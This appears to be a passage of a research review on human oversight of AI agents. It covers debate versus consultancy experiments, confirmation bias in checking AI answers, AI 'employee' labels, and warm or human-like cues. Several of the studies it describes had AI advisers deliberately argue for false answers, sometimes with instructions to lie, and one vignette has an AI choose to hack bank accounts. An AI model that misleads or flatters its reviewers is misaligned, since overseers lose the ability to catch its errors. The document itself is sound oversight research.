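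If clear descriptions only save effort, review time should fall while the detection and false alarm rates stay the same. If they make reviewers more willing to approve code, reviewers should flag less of it, whether faulty or sound, with little change in sensitivity (d′). If they direct reviewers' attention, reviewers should find more defects in the parts that the descriptions discuss and fewer elsewhere, which an overall detection rate might not show.

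Another group could be given the structured description but required to spend as long on the code as reviewers without one. If their detection rate recovered, the loss would have come from reading less; otherwise, the description had probably changed how they judged the code or where they looked.

The experiment would need to be much larger than most studies of review displays so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 35% in the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch, researchers would need roughly 370 independent verdicts on faulty changes for each description, and more if each reviewer gave several.

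## What happens when the AI talks to the reviewer about its work?

A written description is the same for every reader, but a reviewer can also question the agent. The developer checking the sales-report fix might ask why the range ends at midnight, or whether the new code could count an order twice. The answers add facts and reasons that the description left out. Conversing also changes how the developer reviews the fix, because they choose the questions, get replies that address their own doubts, and spend time on those replies that they might have spent on the code.

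If reviewers judge better or worse after talking to an AI, the cause could be what the AI said or the conversation itself. Researchers could separate these by giving some people a conversation and others the same arguments as fixed text. Most experiments have instead varied whether the person hears from one adviser or two.

### Consultancy and debate

In a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer, and a person called the judge can question the adviser before deciding. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, on the theory that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a comparison with debate, but it is closer to everyday practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding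 whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy.

Later experiments adapted the rules that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) set out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Suppose the question is whether the sales-report fix counts every order exactly once, and the judge can't see the code. One round of consultancy would go like this:

1. The judge reads the question and the two possible answers, and gives each a probability, say 50%.
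2. The experimenters have picked at random which answer the consultant must defend. Here it is "yes", so the consultant writes that the range now covers the whole of the last day, and quotes the passing tests.
3. The judge replies, perhaps by asking whether an order can fall exactly on midnight. They also update the probabilities, and either stop there or accept a small penalty to hear more.

If the judge continues, the consultant can answer without mentioning renewals, for example by saying that very few customers place an order at exactly midnight.

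In a debate, the two advisers write their opening statements without seeing each other's. One defends the fix as before. The other quotes the comparison that includes the end point and a renewal time-stamped at midnight. The judge can then question either adviser, and from the second round on the advisers also answer each other. Each adviser gets half the space a consultant would, so the judge has no more to read than with a single consultant.

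The debate judge hears about renewals even without thinking to ask, while the consultancy judge has to ask the right question and get a full answer. Both judges take part in a conversation, so a difference in their verdicts would mostly come from what they are told.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the advisers had read and the judges hadn't. Advisers could show short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them student debaters, served as both advisers and judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in which all the advisers were language models. For each turn, their software generated 16 arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.

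| Advisers | Correct verdicts after debate | Correct verdicts after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because its arguments for wrong answers were noticeably clumsy. GPT-4's weakness at defending wrong answers probably explains why debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the adviser. Models have since become far more persuasive, so this weakness is no reassurance about current ones.

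The errors support the idea that content made the difference. In 52% of wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate judges made different mistakes, overlooking a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of their wrong verdicts and stopping after one round, before either adviser could answer the other, in 25%.

Consultancy also left judges too sure of themselves. Each judge's score was

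score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they asked for. A judge who stops at once on 50% scores −1. Someone who gives the right answer 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, but someone who gives the wrong answer 90% scores about −3.4. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies, so the typical judge in a consultancy would have done better to declare 50% and leave.

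Khan's team also tested conversation more directly by comparing judges who could question the advisers with judges who only read what the advisers wrote. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that letting the judge question a consultant made little difference. Being able to ask questions apparently didn't help judges find the truth, at least when the adviser could decide what to reveal.

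Judges in these experiments depended on their advisers because they couldn't read the story, whereas a code reviewer can usually read the code. In experiments with AI judges that had nothing hidden from them, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, so the ten-point gaps in the table may not apply to ordinary review.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Few reviewers start out undecided about a claim. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had firm views. Half of its 68 participants broadly accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds of interaction with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources.

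Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Debate's advantage was concentrated among people with mainstream views. When they began with the right answer, they ended with the wrong one in 36% of consultancies and 13% of debates (22.9% of all their consultancies and 8.6% of all their debates). Among sceptics, the two formats didn't differ significantly.

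The consultancies can be divided by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, agreed with the judge | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Right, disagreed | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Wrong, agreed with the judge | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
| Wrong, disagreed | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

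Judges did respond to the quality of the case. Consultants who were right persuaded 75% of the judges who disagreed with them, but consultants who were wrong still talked 51% of correct judges out of their answers. If a judge who rejects wrong advice counts as detecting an error, the detection rate was 37% and the false alarm rate 16%, which gives a d′ of about 0.7, compared with 1.5 for the imaginary Tom.

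*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person judged only one session, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

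The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started ten points behind. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't significant.

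### Why the AI's error rate changes the result

In all of these experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls it "forced false advocacy" and treats it as a handicap for consultancy. An agent in ordinary use gets most of its work right, so a reviewer who accepts everything, like the imaginary Ines, seems better at reviewing than she is.

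In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions where the consultant was right and 37% where it was wrong. If those two rates stayed the same while the consultant became more reliable, judges would be right more often overall.

| Advice that is right | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 75% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

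The same judge does better than blind acceptance in the first row and worse in the other two. Blind acceptance becomes better once more than about 70% of the advice is right. A format can therefore look helpful at a 50% error rate and pointless at 25%, even though people are equally good at telling right from wrong in both cases.

The two rates could also change. Someone who knows that the AI is usually right has good reason to believe its answer before hearing any argument, and may then scrutinise the argument less.

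### When the reviewer knows the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies, telling participants that the model was usually but not always correct. In the first, 192 people each answered four hard questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

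Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. People who had read both sides scored 73% and the others 69%, and the planned tests found no significant benefit from the extra arguments. On the questions the model got wrong, however, people who had read both sides did significantly better than the others. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

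It also seems to conflict with the experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which candidate answers with reasons made people worse at correcting the model. But their comparison group had no help, whereas everyone here talked to the model. Both results would make sense if hearing two sides is better than hearing one, but worse for catching errors than hearing neither.

Participants finished with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong (37.5%). The overall accuracy implies that they did so in about 82% of cases where the model had been right. These rates are almost identical to those in the COVID-19 consultancies, which used different people, questions and models. Some of the match must be luck, but a little over a third is probably a fair guess for how often someone who questions a single AI adviser about an unfamiliar subject will detect a wrong answer.

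Even that figure overstates how much the questioning helped. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it, so the participant only had to agree. In 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

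The error rate also seems to have affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. In the COVID-19 study, where advice was right half the time, the match was better after debate than after consultancy. In Recchia's first study, the match was worse for people who had read both sides than for those who hadn't. Those who hadn't were more confident in the model, and their confidence was usually justified because the model was right three quarters of the time.

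The same team reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. The result also fits participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise taking the model's word. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and it requires no skill at judging arguments.

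### Research that confirms the answer

Reviewers might do better if they checked the AI's claims against other sources. In Recchia's second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. They couldn't talk to the model, but they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also got a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

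The list didn't help. People who had it scored 73% and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so some participants probably spent their 20 minutes on unhelpful points.

Participants were more confident in the model's answer after researching it than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many correct statements, and verifying each one could make the conclusion seem more reliable. The effect persisted in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for every right answer.

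Another possible explanation is that a question that misleads GPT-4 may also mislead someone searching the web, whether or not they have seen GPT-4's answer. Ruling this out would require a good number of people to research the same questions without seeing the answer, and only ten did. Those ten averaged 73%, no worse than the people with AI help, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored 50% and 58%. Most of the people who had seen GPT-4's answer scored close to its own 75%, as they would if they had largely deferred to it.

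If confirmation bias is the cause, it can start before any conversation. Recchia and colleagues point out that a reviewer who knows what the model has claimed, or can guess, is already under a consultant's influence. A developer who reads "all tests pass" before opening the code is in that position.

### A conversation against a one-line hint

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared advice given in conversation with static advice. In the most relevant of its four experiments, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and said how confident they were. They then got advice on five of the questions. Some students talked to GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes, while others saw a single line naming the "correct answer", with no reasons.

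The last of the five questions was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. In conversation, it changed the student's answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for the hint.

The researchers also varied whether the adviser was right or wrong on the first four questions, and whether students learned the correct answer after each one.

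| Adviser's record | Correct answers shown | Gave up the right answer after a conversation | Gave up the right answer after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Four wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Four right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Four wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Conversation was at least twice as persuasive as the hint in every row. When students did not see the correct answers, they showed no sign of trusting a bad adviser less. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with questions they were unsure about, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four changed 89% of answers, and one that had been right every time changed 90%. Reviewers who never learn which of their approvals were mistakes are in the same situation.

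Even students who saw the correct answers, and who rated the bad adviser as unreliable (2.5 out of 7), followed it 61% of the time when unsure of their own answer. People who said they knew the subject well were no better at resisting it, although people who enjoy thinking hard were.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversing, because the hint contained no arguments, and a written argument might have worked as well. Longer conversations were no more persuasive than short ones, and Khan's team found little difference between reading and questioning, so the arguments may explain most of the effect. Flattery in the adviser's opening message was associated with success, but it wasn't randomly assigned. A third group that read a fixed argument of similar length would have helped to show whether conversing added anything.

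Conversation also gave people some ability to tell good advice from bad. On the first four questions, where students were fairly confident, those who weren't shown the correct answers changed their answer 81% of the time when an adviser who disagreed with them was right and 48% of the time when the adviser was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. If resisting wrong advice counts as detecting it, d′ was about 0.9 for conversations and slightly below zero for hints. The students who conversed were better judges of the advice but also much more willing to accept it, so they gave up more right answers than students who saw only a hint.

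The improvement in judgement depended on what people already believed. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimate that a true claim was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one to someone 90% sure of the opposite, but only about one point more persuasive to someone 50% sure. So a developer who knows how the shop's subscriptions work might learn something by questioning the agent, while one new to the project would probably just become more willing to approve the fix.

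These advisers had instructions to persuade, using false statements if necessary, and the students earned nothing for being right. Most agents have no such instructions, but an honest agent can also make false claims fluently. When students realised that the adviser was often wrong, they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

### Reading about the work instead of looking at it

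Reviewers who spend time reading an agent's words have less time to look at its work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, where 22 people supervised recorded runs of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Each of the 16 tasks used a website with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked box that shared the user's data. Participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised the agent on the other eight. While supervising, they saw the agent's plan as text in one panel and its actions on the page in another.

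Most participants switched between the panels, but some relied only on the plan, so they could not have noticed a pre-ticked box that the plan didn't mention. Eight said they went back and forth and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took up attention they could have given to the website.

Participants who did watch the page tended to look where the agent was working. Several examined only the product it had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves.

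Yet under supervision, the manipulation succeeded less often in ten tasks, equally often in four and more often in two. Operator avoided many of the traps without help, and participants tended to stop a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping protected them from manipulation they hadn't noticed, but it left the task unfinished.

Participants watched a recording, so they couldn't ask questions through the text panel. A live conversation might hold their attention even more, or it might let them ask about the parts of the page they hadn't seen. Each figure comes from about 11 people, so small differences between tasks mean little. One participant's suggestion would work in either case: the agent could highlight the important terms on the page itself instead of producing a long text about them.

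## Does giving an AI a name and a job title make people check it less?

The developer in the sales-report example might receive the same faulty fix from "the coding tool" or from "Sam, senior engineer". The developer might treat the tool's fix as a draft to verify, but Sam's as a colleague's finished work.

Many companies already present AI as an employee. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. About 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers define an "AI employee" as an agent with a formal role. For example, an agent that matches invoices to orders might have a job title and monthly performance reviews, and need a manager's approval before making any payment. The underlying technology is often the same as in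 an agent that isn't called an employee.

### One set of documents, three authors

A research firm with a network of professional experts recruited the managers. They all worked in human resources or finance in the private sector, had at least two years' experience, and reviewed job descriptions or budgets at least once a quarter. About a week after the survey, the researchers invited them to an experiment. Of the 857 who took part, 44 failed an attention check, which left 813.

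Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same for everyone in the same field, but the researchers randomly varied what managers read about their origin:

- 261 managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft them.
- 274 read that ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, had drafted them.
- 278 read that Alex, a human employee who reported to them, had drafted them.

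The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of planted errors that a manager flagged) with precision (the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used F1 to compare agents' reports with their logs.

If a document has ten errors and a manager makes five flags, four of them correct, then recall (the detection rate across individual errors) is 0.4, precision is 0.8, and F1 is 2 × 4 / (5 + 10), or about 0.53.

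Across all managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on review quality, requests for further review or the other main outcomes. The estimated change in recall was less than half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +4 points. Most managers who read about ALEX-3 could later say who had drafted the documents, so they hadn't overlooked the label.

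The result differed for managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. The table gives the March 2026 draft's estimates, with F1 scored out of 100.

| Outcome | AI tool, firms with AI on the chart | Change with AI employee, same firms | Change with human employee, same firms | Change with AI employee, all managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 44 | −7 | +5 | 0 |
| Planted errors flagged | 37% | −7 points | +5 points | 0 |
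| Flags that were right | 70% | −8 points | +2 points | −3 points |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 50% | +22 points | −14 points | +3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points | +6 points | −2 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | not applicable | +3 points |

In these firms, managers flagged about 37 of every 100 errors when they thought the drafts came from a tool, and about 30 when they thought an AI employee had written them. Careless reading seems a more likely reason than a higher threshold for flagging errors. Reviewers who demand more evidence before flagging anything should also make fewer false flags, but the figures suggest the managers made about as many in both cases. However, the fall in precision is less certain than the fall in recall.

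### How the result changed in the retelling

The draft puts the fall at 16%, which is 7 points of F1 divided by the starting score of 44. The same 7-point fall in recall, from 37%, would be about 19%. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues from the same research team, reports 18% fewer errors caught. The choice of measure may explain the difference. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version of the paper, which again gives a fall of about 16% for managers with AI on the org chart and almost none for the rest.

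Other accounts omit that restriction or mention it late. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reports the 18% fall and a 44% rise in requests for review (22 points, from a starting rate of 50%) as if they applied to managers in general. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, does much the same. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) opens with the general claim but later explains that the stated source made little difference overall and that the fall occurred in firms with AI on the chart.

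Rogelberg also reports that the AI-employee label made people more worried about being replaced, but in the March draft the label had no significant effect on job insecurity. In the draft's survey, job insecurity was higher among managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate, but this is a correlation.

### Asking for a second reviewer

Kropp told Rogelberg that the extra requests for review amounted to "passing the buck". The design of the experiment allows a kinder reading.

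The researchers expected most managers to want a second review if it was free, so they also planned a version of the question with stakes. Nearly every manager did ask for the free review. In the version with stakes, managers who asked for a review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't ask kept what they had. Since managers typically caught well under half the errors, asking was usually the right choice.

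In firms that list AI on their org chart, managers reviewed the documents less well when the AI was labelled an employee, but they seem to have known that they needed help. The label made them about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly whether to get help, asking for it when they had reviewed badly and declining it when they had reviewed well.

As a rough calculation, suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first one missed. With the tool label, the first reviewer catches 37 errors in 100 and asks for help half the time, so the company catches about 49. With the AI-employee label, the first reviewer catches only 30 but asks for help 72% of the time, so the company still catches about 49 but needs about 44% more second reviews. This calculation probably favours the AI-employee label, which relies more on second reviews, because errors that one person misses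 are likely to be harder for the next person too. If no second reviewer is available, the company misses more errors with the AI-employee label.

### Responsibility that the AI can't bear

Wiles and colleagues argue that the label changes who people think is responsible for an error. A manager who uses a spreadsheet expects to answer for its contents. Wiles told HCAMag that people who started calling the spreadsheet Steve might come to believe that "Steve made a mistake". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose company talks this way about an agent called Kevin.

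A human employee who makes a mistake may get a poor review or lose a bonus, but an AI system can't. The paper calls the resulting gap an accountability wedge. Managers feel that the AI is responsible, but the organisation can still only hold people to account. If managers check carefully because they expect to answer for errors, they may check less when the blame seems to lie with the AI.

Managers who read about Alex, the human employee, caught no fewer errors than those who read about a tool, either overall or in firms with AI on the chart. This suggests that handing work to a subordinate doesn't in itself make managers careless. Wiles's explanation, according to The Star, is that managers feel answerable for mistakes by people on their team but not for those of an AI employee.

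The responsibility ratings only partly support that explanation. Across all firms, managers assigned themselves 56% of the responsibility for Alex's drafts and 59% for the tool's, so they didn't feel more answerable for a person's work. They assigned much more to "my team" when the drafts came from Alex, but the question had no separate entry for him, so they may have meant that share for Alex himself. Managers also gave these ratings after the review, so some who knew they had done badly may have blamed the AI. The shift in responsibility would then be a result of poor checking, not its cause.

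The paper's formal comparison with the human-employee group adds less than it seems to. The researchers reran their statistical model with that group as the baseline and again found that the label's effect on F1 differed by −8.4 points between firms with AI on the chart and other firms. Changing the baseline couldn't alter this estimate, because the model assumes that working in a firm with AI on the chart affects the tool group and the human-employee group equally. The gain of 5 points in the table comes from a separate model that drops this assumption for the human-employee group. That gain supports the researchers' view, but the draft doesn't directly test the two employee labels against each other within these firms.

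The assumption probably also exaggerates the main result a little. Managers in the tool group scored about 5 points lower in firms with AI on the chart than elsewhere, but the model pools them with the human-employee group and estimates a difference of 2.5 points. Comparing only the two AI groups within these firms would probably show a fall of somewhat less than 7 points.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

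The researchers could randomise the label but not which firms had AI agents on their organisation charts, so the experiment can't show that adding an agent to a chart makes people check it less. Firms with agents on their charts were larger and keener on AI, and 43% of their respondents were in the lowest of three management ranks, compared with 30% at other firms. Any of these differences could affect how managers respond to an AI employee.

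Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry produced the same pattern, and none did. That makes those explanations less likely, but the researchers tested them one at a time and didn't test management rank.

The subgroup was also small. If 23% of the 813 managers came from firms with AI on the chart, there were about 190 of them, or roughly 60 per label. The difference in F1 between the two kinds of firm has a p-value of about 0.03, so a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the label worked the same way in both. The evidence is stronger for more requests for review (p of about 0.004) and weaker for the shifts in responsibility (p between 0.06 and 0.08).

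Such figures mean less if researchers look at several subgroups and emphasise the one that shows an effect. With four independent subgroup comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is about 19%. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention firms with AI on their charts. The researchers may have planned that comparison in the full analysis plan, which isn't public. They did ask about the charts before the experiment, so the label couldn't have influenced the answers.

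The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group had "recently started using" the tool and had produced the drafts with it themselves, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had written the drafts. Some managers may have checked less because ALEX-3 seemed established or because the draft wasn't their own. Alex had also been there for six months, which counts against the first explanation, but his description called him a recent hire.

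The evidence is a plausible warning for firms that already treat agents as staff, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A new experiment with participants only from such firms and a comparison specified in advance would resolve much of the doubt.

### Experiments in which people blame the human more

Other research from 2026 seems to point the opposite way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, reports four experiments with 1,801 people, who read about a two-member bank team that made a mistake with loan applications. The first member was always human, and the second was either an AI system or another person. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale where 100 meant that the first member was entirely responsible.

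| Mistake | Whose responsibility participants rated | Partner was an AI | Partner was a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, first experiment | Their own | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified client finances | Another employee's | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 65 | 54 |
| Unaffordable loans | Their own | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination, fourth experiment | Another employee's | 64 | 55 |
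| Discrimination, fourth experiment | Their own | 56 | 45 |

People consistently assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI, even when they were that human themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as having less freedom to choose. In their second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, and participants judged imaginary mistakes rather than checking documents.

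### How both results can hold

Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI partner with a human one, while the main result from Wiles and colleagues compares an AI employee with an AI tool. A manager could feel more responsible for an AI employee's work than for a person's, but less responsible than for work they had produced with an AI tool.

In the org-chart experiment, managers in firms without AI on the chart assigned themselves about 4 points more responsibility when the employee was an AI than when it was human. The difference wasn't significant, but it was in the same direction as Nyilasy and colleagues found in the loan experiments. In firms with AI on the chart, the model's estimate was about 6 points less responsibility when the employee was an AI. The experiments may therefore conflict only in firms where an AI employee is already a familiar idea.

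Perceived autonomy could explain why those firms differ. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado had about 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI hacked bank accounts. When a human had told the AI to make money by hacking, people blamed the human more (87 out of 100, against 47 for the AI). When the human had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they blamed the AI more (74, against 50 for the human). Letting the AI choose the goal too made little further difference.

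A manager whose company gives agents job descriptions and some authority to act may think of ALEX-3 as choosing how to do its work, while a manager elsewhere may see the same description as a fancy name for software. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found might reverse if an AI were given broad authority, but they didn't test this. Wiles and colleagues didn't measure perceived autonomy, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

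Beliefs about AI could matter too. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (2026), Gonzalez, Amo and Smith found that people who expected automation to be perfect blamed a human analyst less and the AI more. The study had only 48 participants, so this is weak evidence. But managers in firms with AI on the organisation chart were also more likely to say generative AI helped them do their jobs better.

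Accepting blame also differs from checking carefully. Participants in the loan experiments already knew that something had gone wrong, whereas a reviewer has to decide how carefully to check before knowing whether there are any errors. Someone could skim a budget and still sincerely accept responsibility when an error was found later. To connect the two lines of research, experimenters would need to vary how much authority an AI has and measure both who people hold responsible and how many errors they catch.

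HCAMag reports that Wiles advises making a named person answerable for each agent's work. The experiment didn't test whether this restores careful checking. It did find that calling an AI agent an employee didn't significantly increase managers' wish to adopt AI tools, though Kropp says companies hope the label will make staff more willing to accept AI. A company that dropped the label would therefore have little evidence that it was giving anything up.

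## When do human-like language and appearance distort judgement?

A job title is only one way to present software as a person. The agent that fixed the sales report could also begin its final message with "Great catch!", write in slang, speak aloud or appear beside a smiling face. None of these is evidence about the date range, but they might still affect how readily the developer accepts the fix.

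*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts human-like cues into four types, which are perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive. The table applies most of this scheme to the sales-report fix.

| Cue | Kind | Example | Could it help a reviewer find the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, voice or apparent gender | Perceptual | A portrait beside the closing message | No |
| First-person wording | Linguistic | "I fixed the date range" | No |
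| Warmth | Linguistic | "Great catch! Happy to help" | No |
| Dialect | Linguistic | The same message in slang | No |
| Stated confidence or doubt | Cognitive | "I'm not sure whether orders can fall on midnight" | Yes, if the agent is more often wrong when it sounds unsure |

Human-like cues don't always occur together. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) collected verdicts from four models on 690 simulated quarrels. Gemini 2.5 Flash used first-person pronouns in 84% of its replies and GPT-4.1 Mini in 12%, yet GPT-4.1 Mini's style scored as the warmest. A finding about warmth therefore may not apply to first-person wording.

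Warnings about such cues usually assume a chain of effects:

1. The cue makes the system seem to have a mind, or to be competent or kind.
2. That impression makes the reviewer trust it more.
3. The reviewer checks its work less.
4. More errors get through.

Many experiments stop at the second step and never measure missed errors.

### Faces and gender

In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) had people solve a visual puzzle together online. An "AI manager" then awarded a bonus to one player, who was in fact chosen at random, and the players rated the manager.

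In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a sentence about the manager that varied its pronoun and how capable it sounded. Gender had no detectable effect on any of the six ratings. Describing the manager as highly competent improved the ratings, mainly among people who hadn't won. In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw only a face. To make the faces, the researchers had asked other people to choose repeatedly which blurred version of one face looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman. They then averaged the chosen versions. People who saw the face as feminine rated the manager more competent and trustworthy than people who saw it as masculine.

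These effects were very small. Perceived gender accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either rating, while winning or losing accounted for 6–7%. People judged the face's femininity at the end, so their opinion of the manager could have influenced that judgement.

Han and colleagues conclude that a face draws attention away from information about competence and towards stereotypes. But the cues to competence were also much fainter in the face experiment, which used slight differences between blurred images instead of a sentence listing strengths. Showing people the same sentence with and without a face would be a better test. No participant checked the manager's work, so the experiments provide evidence only about impressions and trust. They also used still images, and none of the other experiments discussed here tested a spoken AI voice.

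### Dialect

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) measured what people did as well as what they felt. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Each person watched two short videos and answered questions about hard-to-notice details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could use an AI's suggestion or answer themselves. The AI used the participant's own dialect for one video and standard American English for the other.

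Speakers of African American English accepted slightly fewer suggestions from the AI that used their dialect than from the one that used standard English (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations), and they trusted it less. The researchers had expected a shared dialect to increase reliance. One participant said it "sounds like a joke and not natural". Speakers of Queer slang felt more strongly that the slang-using AI was a social presence, but they didn't trust it more. They also accepted slightly fewer of its suggestions, though the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). The abstract's claim that both groups relied more on standard English is therefore too strong.

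An AI can therefore seem more like a person without gaining trust. But the study counted all accepted suggestions together, right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether the speakers of African American English avoided some errors or rejected some good advice.

### Warmth and wrong answers

The best evidence that a friendly manner affects whether people accept errors comes from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). The study gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had a warm one, which gave the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words, "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer of more help at the end. Everyone could search the web, and a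 browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). Someone who would otherwise agree with half the wrong answers would then agree with about two thirds.

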